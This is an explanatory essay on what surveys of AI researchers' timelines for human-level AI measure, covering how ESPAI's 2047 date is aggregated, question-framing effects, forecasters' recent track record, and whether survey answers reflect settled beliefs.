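# What surveys of AI researchers' timelines measure: the field's opinion or the arrival of human-level AI

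## What the surveys ask and how a headline date is made

In AI timeline surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do what humans can do. Researchers call such an estimate a "timeline", whether it is a single year or a set of probabilities spread over many years. The practice goes back to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach the intelligence of an adult human. He published their answers in 1973. The polls have since grown much larger. News stories and research reviews now cite the year 2047 from a 2023 poll, in which researchers' combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by then.

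That date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gave three rough points on a curve, and the survey team combined about 1,700 such sets of points into a single year, 2047. What that year means depends on how the team combined the answers and on exactly what the respondents thought they were dating.

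### The main surveys

Michie's respondents chose among spans of years. Later pollsters asked for probabilities, so a respondent could call something possible by 2040 and likely by 2080. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported answers they collected in 2012 and 2013 from four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The paper appeared on a preprint server in August 2025, so readers can easily find it with a date twelve years later than its data.

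In 2016 Grace and four colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences and people who had answered in 2016, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). ESPAI resumed in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that round and the next in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the later round, they invited about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, up from two, and 15% took part. The latest round dates from December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. It had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

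| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | published 1973 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | none (respondents chose a span of years) |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | participants in AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 2061 |
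| Zhang and colleagues | late 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | authors from six AI venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | authors from top AI venues | 1,580 | no HLMI year in AI Impacts' overview |

The entries in the last column are not directly comparable, because the surveys defined the milestone differently and used different statistics. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. ESPAI asked about machines that can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Müller and Bostrom's range of 2040–2050 is the median respondent's answer, the middle one when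 all the answers are put in order, while the ESPAI years come from averaged curves.

Comparisons between ESPAI surveys are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly fixed. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Even so, the reported date for a single survey can vary slightly. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first gave the 2022 result as 37 years away, in 2059. AI Impacts' wiki gives the less rounded figure of 36.6 years, and the later journal paper gives 2060.

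The most telling public figure so far from the 2024 round is a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) takes this figure from the survey's full results. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

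### The two milestones

ESPAI respondents estimate when AI will reach a long list of achievements. In 2023 the list had 39 fairly narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website from scratch, or writing a new song that listeners could not distinguish from a real Taylor Swift song. Each respondent judged four of them. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For all but six of the 39 tasks, respondents as a group expected at least a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years. The headline dates come from two much broader questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

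One of these, HLMI, is about tasks and arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey team asks respondents to leave aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also asks them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

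Each of these phrases affects the date. "Every task" is a strict standard, since a single task that people still do more cheaply is enough to delay HLMI. The instruction about feasibility makes the date earlier, because the milestone is met as soon as someone could build the machines, even if no firm has bought one. An HLMI year is therefore not a prediction of when people lose their jobs. The assumption about science makes the estimate conditional. An unconditional probability of HLMI by 2047 would also have to account for wars and other calamities, which can only push the date later. Respondents must decide for themselves whether a government-ordered slowdown would count as a "major negative disruption".

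The other question is about occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines working without human help could do it better than people and at lower cost, and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Respondents first estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will become automatable. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate its date, before giving a date for FAOL. In 2023, 774 people answered the FAOL question and 1,714 the HLMI question. Both numbers are below the total of 2,778 respondents because the team asks most questions of a random fraction of them. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this allows the team to ask more questions without biasing the answers to any of them.

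Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the 2023 date for FAOL was 2116, nearly seventy years after the one for HLMI. The earlier date is the one that gets quoted. In 2022, Grace noted beside her headline year that it left out the FAOL answers, and she called the omission biased.

### Two ways of answering

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimate the probability that HLMI will have arrived by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, which is the fixed-years framing. The team assigns the framing at random and keeps each person to one framing throughout to avoid confusion.

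The two question formats produce very different answers, although either can express the same forecast. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty can say so in either format, and analysts receive the same three points on a curve of rising probability over time. In 2023, the respondents who supplied years reached an even chance of HLMI after 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. The published date comes from pooling both halves of the sample, which gives 24 years, or 2047. Separately, the halves would have given 2040 and 2057.

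### From three points to one year

The analysts need each person's probability for every year, and they have it for only three. So they draw a smooth curve close to the points. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers determine its form, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that the event happens within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

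where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match three points exactly. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. A gamma curve with k = 3 and θ = 8 years is close to the best available fit, and it gives 13%, 46% and 95% at those years. This moves the respondent's even-odds point only slightly, from twenty years away to a little over 21. The distortion can be larger for people who doubt that HLMI will ever come, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Someone who gives probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20%, and privately thinks the chance will never rise much above 20%, still gets a curve on which HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, though far in the future.

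Next come the averages. For each future year the analysts take the mean of all the individual probabilities:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey combined their answers into one probability curve for the whole group, and the aggregate date is the year that curve crosses 50%, which was 2047. The curve reached 10% in 2027. The paper's abstract gives both dates, but 2027 gets much less attention.

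The same aggregate date can come from a field that agrees or from one that has split into camps. Suppose that only five people answered, and that their curves put the probability of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The mean is 50%, so the aggregate date is 2047, just as it would be if all five had said 50%. Yet three of the five think that HLMI by 2047 is less likely than not, and none of them would name 2047 as the year of even odds. With answers of 60%, 60%, 60%, 10% and 10%, the mean is only 40%, so the aggregate date falls after 2047 even though most of the group expects HLMI by then.

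*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, summarises the 2023 survey as giving a "median estimate" of a 50% probability of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues also write "median year", meaning the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. Readers will naturally picture a researcher in the middle of the field who holds that view, but in the five-person example the person in the middle gives a 40% probability by 2047 and reaches 50% some time later.

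The slope of the curve also matters, because a modest change in opinion moves the date further when the curve is flat. The HLMI curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. If every respondent became five points more doubtful, the date would slip by roughly two and a half years. The FAOL curve takes from 2037 to 2116 to rise by the same amount, about half a point a year, so the same change would move its date by roughly a decade. This may be part of the reason FAOL dates vary so widely from one survey to the next (2136, then 2164, then 2116).

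The raw answers don't require the analyst to use gamma curves or means, and Grace herself called the result "a complicated aggregate forecast" in 2022. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the ESPAI data in two steps, fitting a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregating the distributions. He treated both steps as matters of judgement. AI Impacts published the reanalysis with open-source code, so anyone who prefers other choices can run them on the same answers.

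The example of five respondents shows how much the second step can change the result. An analyst who takes the median of the five probabilities instead of the mean reports a 40% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a later 50% year. Both methods are defensible, and neither misreports anyone's answer. The mean reflects how strongly people hold their views, so two near-certain respondents can outweigh three mildly sceptical ones. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the views at either end are, and its 50% year is the one the middle respondent would give.

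### One number, two readings

Journalists have reported the 2023 result in two ways. VentureBeat's headline was about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks within 20 years, and though VentureBeat mentioned the survey, readers come away with a claim about machines. Pillay (2024) made a claim about researchers, writing in TIME that thanks to Grace "we have some sense of how AI researchers are thinking about the future".

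Read as a forecast, 2047 is an estimate of when HLMI will arrive, much like a panel of doctors' estimate of how long a patient will take to recover. The estimate is good if the respondents know enough about the subject for their average to lie near the truth. Read as opinion, 2047 is a measurement of what one group of people believed in October 2023. The measurement is good if the people who answered resemble those who did not, if they understood the question, and if the averaging represents their views fairly. If HLMI arrived in 2030, the 2023 curve would look too slow as a forecast but would still be just as good a record of opinion.

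People who write about the surveys often switch between the readings without saying so. The 2026 review lists surveys among the methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence, then describes their strength as capturing experts' beliefs. Müller and Bostrom set out to learn "what the distribution of opinions actually is", though most people who look up their paper presumably want to learn about AI itself.

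The difference between the two readings is clearest in the error band. Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around the averaged HLMI curve, and the band for 2023 is visibly narrower than the one for 2022. They explain that the larger sample made them surer of the average respondent's view, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. The band is a margin of error on average opinion. Someone who reads the curve as a forecast could easily mistake the narrower band for growing certainty about when HLMI will come, but polling another 20,000 researchers would narrow it further without making the arrival of HLMI any less uncertain.

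## The argument that the dates record belief and do not predict arrival

The people who run timeline surveys have warned against reading the results as forecasts, and so have their critics. Put together, the warnings make an argument:

1. Skill at building AI is not skill at forecasting it.
2. Researchers give different dates when the survey team changes the wording of the question.
3. Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record.
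4. A survey date is therefore secure as a report of what researchers believed, and weak as a prediction of when HLMI will arrive.

Müller and Bostrom were the first to state this conclusion, writing that they aimed to "gauge the perception" and not to get well-founded predictions, and that they knew predictions about AI were often inaccurate. They didn't hold to this entirely. Their questionnaire opened by asking which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, in the hope that respondents would predict better after thinking about the work involved. They ended by arguing that people should study the effects of superintelligence (machines far beyond human ability) before it is too late, because experts expect it within decades and think it may well be bad for humanity. That recommendation makes sense only if the experts' opinion is some guide to what will happen.

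Grace and colleagues supply the first two premises and part of the third in the limitations section of their own paper. They write that AI experts' predictions should not be taken as "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they also call the predictions an important piece of the puzzle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, rates specific timeline predictions as a signal of low robustness because they have no track record. Language models drafted most of the review, and four researchers directed and checked it.

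### Building AI and forecasting it

The arrival date of HLMI depends on algorithms, but also on how much investors spend, how many chips factories can make and what governments permit. A researcher who designs training methods may know no more about these other factors than the general public. Grace and colleagues say their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. They add that nobody has an established method for making such judgements well, and that subject experts have forecast poorly in other fields. Respondents seem to have worried about this less than the survey teams did. Among those who left comments on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, far more complained that good questions were hard to formulate than mentioned that the future was hard to predict.

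AI researchers may lack forecasting skill, so one remedy is to ask superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and world affairs. But superforecasters don't have the researchers' knowledge of the field, and the RAND review found no empirical basis for deciding whether that knowledge or forecasting skill matters more.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to both the AI experts and the superforecasters on its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In October 2026 Todd, who sits on the panel, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. The evidence is limited,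 but over this period knowledge of AI seems to have helped forecasters more than a good record on geopolitics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups give similar forecasts on most questions, and that where they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress. A group that habitually predicts more progress will forecast more accurately whenever progress is fast, whether its members have insight or are merely enthusiastic. Distinguishing insight from enthusiasm would require a slowdown that the experts predicted before the superforecasters did, and there was none in the last 18 months. Still, the results from that period make it hard to maintain that working in AI is no help at all in forecasting it.

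### Sensitivity to wording

The survey team assigned the two question formats at random, so the two halves of the 2023 sample must have known and believed much the same things. Yet their even-odds dates for HLMI were 17 years apart. Their answers imply different probabilities for the same event in the same year, and at most one of those probabilities can be the right one to act on. Grace and colleagues conclude about their own survey that if seemingly trivial changes of framing move the answers a long way, even the aggregate answer to a given question is not an accurate guide.

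Sensitivity to wording counts against the date as a prediction, but it also counts, perhaps less heavily, against the date as a report of opinion. If a researcher would have said 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other, it isn't obvious which date is the researcher's belief. The claim that survey dates reliably record belief therefore needs separate support, which none of the three premises provides.

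### The track record

When New Scientist covered the 2023 survey in January 2024, the philosopher Émile Torres objected that surveys of AI experts do not have a good track record of forecasting developments in the field, and saw no need to panic over the results. The poor track record is the argument's best-supported premise, though the evidence for it is stranger than the objection suggests.

No one can yet score the headline forecast, because HLMI has not arrived. Even knowing whether it arrived by 2047 would be only weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because the 2023 curve gives a 50% chance of HLMI by then, which fits either outcome equally well. Checking whether a forecaster's 50% predictions come true about half the time takes many resolved questions, and HLMI can arrive only once.

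Critics have therefore relied on older predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of AI timelines and found that those of experts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They also found that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are writing, so the predicted date gets later as time passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which quotes the first finding, warns that the second comes from a limited dataset.

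The surveys fit the pattern poorly. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked the audience how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never, according to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results. In 2011 a smaller conference poll gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI, 39 years ahead. ESPAI respondents gave even odds of human-level AI within 45 years in 2016, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. Müller and Bostrom's own poll comes closest to the pattern, with a median across all respondents of 2040, about 27 years ahead. These polls used different definitions and sampled different groups, so they can't establish a trend. But if forecasters had kept putting human-level AI 39 years away, as they did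 in 2011, their answer in 2023 would have been about 2062, rather than the 2047 that researchers gave.

Narrower milestones are more useful because some of them can already be checked. The worst miss is in mathematics. The ESPAI respondents' median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054, some 29 years after December 2024. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, less than two years after December 2024, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

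Respondents to the earlier surveys also got the order of events wrong. Grace and colleagues report that their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

LEAP's members did better on mathematics, but still not well. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. The experts disagreed widely about the longer term. A quarter put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

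Forecasts of test scores and commercial growth tell a similar story.

| Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median LEAP expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs: 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 | Todd |
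| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help: 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

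The programming result makes the experts look more wrong than they were. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2, which scored 33%, solved five. The experts had allowed five years for a gain of a few problems, which is still far too long, but a score that moves in such large steps will eventually make some forecast look badly wrong.

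Todd isn't neutral either. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and a record of other people's underestimates supports his case. But he includes his own misses, and a September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias. Both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

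Some developments matched the forecasts or fell behind them. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has turned out somewhat too fast overall, and according to Todd, events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

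So the recent record is poor, as Torres said of the earlier one, but mostly because forecasters expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. That record doesn't support the hope that the survey dates are too early.

### Whether late forecasts can be corrected

A clock that is always ten minutes slow is more useful than one that is right on average but varies by an hour, because anyone who knows about the delay can correct for it. If AI forecasters are reliably late, perhaps readers can correct their dates in the same way. Todd suggests, for example, that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

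For researchers, it is much harder to say how large the correction should be. The respondents' forecast for mathematics was off by a factor of about 17. Dividing the 24 years that ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI in October 2023 by 17 gives a date in early 2025, which passed without HLMI. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was only about five months late, while the experts' forecast for the programming test, which had 15 problems, was years late. These forecasts were all too late, but by very different amounts, and other forecasts have been too early. In Michie's poll, 17% of the answers were twenty years, a period that ended in the early 1990s with nothing resembling adult human intelligence in any computer.

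Respondents whose median was 2054 may still have given 2026 some chance. Suppose, for illustration, that their combined curve for the mathematics problem was a gamma curve of the simplest shape (k = 1) with its halfway point 29 years away. It would have given about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. A forecaster who gives twenty-five things a 4% chance each should expect one of them to happen. With the narrower shape k = 3, the chance would have been below 0.1%, and the forecast would look much worse. So one early arrival can be bad luck or a serious error, depending on how much probability the respondents gave to the near future.

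Several early arrivals are harder to attribute to luck than one, but these were not independent. Faster improvement in AI models from 2024 on led to the results in programming, mathematics and long tasks. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have predicted all of these results too late, which is closer to making one large mistake than five.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the new one and the old. He had also misjudged how scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months may expect another two points every six months, which would bring it to 10% two years after the start. If the score keeps doubling every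 six months, it reaches 32% by then. Todd says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. This is evidence that forecasters can learn from such misses, at least if they review them. The LEAP experts who expected 14% on the programming test gave their answers at about the time Todd says he had corrected his errors.

Nobody has shown that the correction carries over to HLMI. A forecaster who has learned to expect faster gains on tests may still have good reason to keep a distant date for HLMI, since no benchmark measures "every task". As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains could be close to general intelligence or a long way from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. A researcher could be wrong by decades about mathematics and still be roughly right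 about when the last job will be automated.

Forecasts that proved too late are a reason to take early dates more seriously than the surveys alone would suggest, but they don't establish how many years to subtract from 2047.

### What an unreliable opinion is worth

The argument so far could support either of two conclusions. The strong one is that survey dates have no predictive value, so learning what researchers expect should not change anyone's mind about HLMI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a similar criticism, that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predictions about the future of AI. The weak conclusion is that the dates have some predictive value, though no one knows how much. People easily move from the weak conclusion to the strong one because they take "unreliable" to mean nearly the same thing as "worthless".

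A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that HLMI either is coming soon or isn't, and that the field as a whole reports either "soon" or "not soon". Suppose also that the field is barely better than a coin. When HLMI really is coming soon, the field says "soon" 60% of the time. When it isn't, the field says "soon" 40% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and hears "soon" should update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

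new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1 × 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so the opinion of a whole profession has moved this person ten percentage points, from 50%. Someone who began at 20% would also move slightly, to 27%, and someone who began at 90% would move to 93%.

In this example, the strong conclusion is that the ratio equals exactly one, meaning that researchers would be just as likely to say "soon" whether or not HLMI was near. For that to be true, researchers would have to learn nothing relevant to the question from their experiments, colleagues or computers. The premises about skill, wording and past record are reasons to put the ratio nearer to one than the word "expert" would suggest, but not at exactly one. Armstrong and Sotala's finding comes closest to supporting a ratio of one, since expert predictions that look the same as a layman's may contain nothing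 that a layman doesn't know. But the outcomes of most of the predictions they compared were still unknown. On the questions that have since resolved, the experts were closer to the right answer than the public.

A habit of being late does not push the ratio towards one either. A biased field can still be highly informative if readers know which way it is biased. Suppose a cautious field says "soon" only 30% of the time when HLMI is near and 5% of the time when it isn't. This field misses most of the arrivals it is asked about. But it is six times as likely to say "soon" when HLMI is near, so someone who starts at even odds should raise their probability that HLMI is near to 86% on hearing "soon". On hearing "not soon", the same person should lower it only to 42%.

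Another reply, which Grace and colleagues make themselves, is that an average can be accurate even when most individual guesses are not. They note that respondents' answers to many questions differed so much that few can be near the truth, but that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. Grace repeats in the *FAQ* that the scatter "says nothing about whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good".

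How far averaging helps depends on what sort of error there is. Let each person's probability of HLMI by 2047 differ from the best available estimate by a bias b that everyone shares, plus a personal error with a typical size of σ. If the personal errors are independent, the average of n people has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With 1,714 respondents, personal errors of 30 percentage points add less than one point to the error of the average. Averaging does not reduce the shared bias, which would be the same if the team surveyed every AI researcher alive. If everyone leans 15 points too low because none of them foresaw the acceleration of 2024, the average is 15 points too low. There is good evidence for two errors, the effect of the question format and the recent lateness of the forecasts, and both are shared. Averaging therefore deals with the objection that researchers disagree,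 but does very little about the other objections.

For the same reason, a large sample isn't overwhelming evidence. If ten researchers each had the 60-to-40 reliability of the example, reached their views independently and all said "soon", the odds would multiply to 58 to 1. But AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so they know mostly the same things. A thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent researchers would.

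One question in the 2023 survey offers a modest check on whether respondents were drawing on what they know about their own work. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it, and the team extended each answer forward at a constant pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 when the team asked about HLMI directly. The direct answers were therefore broadly consistent with what researchers said about the work they knew best. But the same people supplied both figures, so the agreement could reflect a shared mood, and a projection for one area is not a projection for all tasks. The same projection is also more than seventy years earlier than the answer to the question about occupations.

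The premises support the weak conclusion but not the strong one. Researchers' dates are some evidence about HLMI, but the size of the ratio is unknown. Measuring it would require a series of cases in which the field predicted whether something comparable would arrive soon and the outcome is known. No such series exists for human-level AI.

### Guesses that policy cannot avoid

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025, Grace defends publishing researchers' guesses even though she sees little reason to think them highly reliable. One of her two reasons for listening to them anyway doesn't require them to be accurate. People had often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about it wiping out humanity, and if that were true, the public could reasonably take comfort in it. The survey found that researchers were uncertain and in many cases worried, which removes that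 comfort even if their probabilities are poor. Here Grace uses the survey purely as a measurement of opinion.

Grace's other reason does depend on reading the dates as forecasts. Any decision about whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully rests on a guess about how the technology will turn out. A minister who declines to prepare for HLMI has in effect guessed that it is far away or harmless. Grace argues that someone's guess will settle the matter anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

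She allows that trustworthy quantitative models would be better still, but the ones available do not agree closely enough to replace opinion. Grace and colleagues list median dates from several. A model that compares the computation used in training AI with that of biological brains gave 2052, and one based on copying a human brain in software gave 2064. Two others gave dates after 2100, and a model that counts the insights still needed gave a date after the year 3000. The dates differ partly because some models forecast AI that transforms the economy and others forecast general intelligence. Forecasts based on judgement were closer together. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025, and a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety gave 2043. A planner who rejects the survey because it is only opinion would have to rely on other opinions or on models whose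 dates span more than 900 years.

The weakness of the evidence matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a government can spend one billion on preparations that would save it ten billion if HLMI arrived by 2047 and would be wasted otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of HLMI by then is above 10%. The 2023 survey's estimate was 50%. Even if that figure is four times too high, the true chance is 12.5% and the government should still spend the money. But if the preparations cost six billion, the chance has to exceed 60%, and the survey isn't reliable enough to show whether it does.

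*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the harms of preparing too early are hard to count, because they include research that nobody started and small companies that could not afford to comply with the rules. A government that leaves these out will underestimate the harm of preparing and set too low a threshold for acting. The review also notes that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Grace advises treating the survey figures as rough estimates, and often responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems they point to before acting on the exact numbers.

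## Whether the answers express settled beliefs

Reading 2047 as a record of opinion assumes that the respondents had an opinion before they were surveyed, and some may not have. People will usually answer a question they have never considered, and a reader can't tell from the number alone how much thought went into it. Political scientists found this problem in voter polls long before anyone surveyed machine learning researchers, and they still disagree about what such answers represent.

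### Non-attitudes and considerations

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, compared the answers that the same American voters gave to the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

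Voters who were slowly changing their minds would have given less similar answers four years apart than two years apart. Converse found no such difference. He concluded that the voters were a mixture of a "hard core" with fixed opinions and a remainder who answered at random. If p is the share with fixed opinions, the share who take the same side twice is

p + (1 − p)/2

because half of the random answerers repeat themselves by luck. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives p = 0.3, so on such a question only three voters in ten would have had an opinion to report. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, and the other questions less well. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named these unstable views "non-attitudes" in an essay of 1970.

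Converse addressed the possible criticism that the questions were vague by picking out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the wording was clear enough for people who already cared about the issue. Other researchers still held that nearly everyone has a stable "true attitude" and that changes in their answers are measurement error. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) objected that this "error" makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers and that nobody could explain it.

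Their own account is that most people hold several ideas about an issue that point in different directions. They call each reason for favouring one side a consideration. Respondents answer from the few considerations that come to mind, and they draw too heavily on whatever the questionnaire or recent events have just reminded them of. One of their examples is a man who thinks the rich mostly don't deserve their money but is angry at people who claim welfare and refuse to work. He cannot decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, and his answer depends on which of these opinions he is thinking about.

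Zaller and Feldman also describe a Cold War experiment on question order. Interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37% agreed. They asked the other half first whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and 73% then agreed to let communist reporters in. Zaller and Feldman note that such effects also occur among sophisticated respondents. But Zaller has since acknowledged that his book developing the theory leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of "issue publics", the minorities who care about a particular subject.

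AI researchers' expertise may not make their answers about AI more like the political opinions of members of Congress than those of voters. Coppock and Green (2022) found that their sample of political elites lacked "dynamic constraint", meaning that when one opinion changed, the related ones did not change with it. They suggest that elites' opinions look consistent partly because other people chide them for inconsistency. An AI researcher who gives an anonymous date for HLMI has little reason to fear such criticism.

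ESPAI cannot repeat Converse's test, because it draws a new sample each time. The HLMI date was nearly the same in 2016 (2061) and 2022 (2060), but that doesn't show settled beliefs, because a crowd of people answering at random from the same spread of years would also give much the same average twice. ESPAI can, however, show whether the average moves when the team changes the question. If answers were purely random, the two halves of a randomly divided sample would give about the same average, even if the halves saw different wording. If respondents answer from whatever comes to mind, the average should shift with the wording.

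### Every task and every job

In 2023, as in earlier rounds, the aggregate forecast differed by decades depending on whether the question asked about tasks or jobs. It was 2047 for HLMI, when machines can do every task, and 2116 for FAOL, when they can do every job. Grace (2017) observed in *Some survey results!* that FAOL logically has to come first, since jobs consist of tasks. The FAOL question also requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, which is if anything the easier standard.

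Few respondents, if any, contradicted themselves outright. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants received the HLMI question and others received the FAOL question. Because the survey team assigned them at random, the two groups must have held much the same views on average. If the HLMI group had received the FAOL question, it would presumably have given a date around 2116.

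The plainest figures come from 2016, because Grace published the median answers to each version before any curve-fitting.

| Question in 2016 | HLMI version | Occupations version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | no question |
| Chance within 50 years | no question | 3% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
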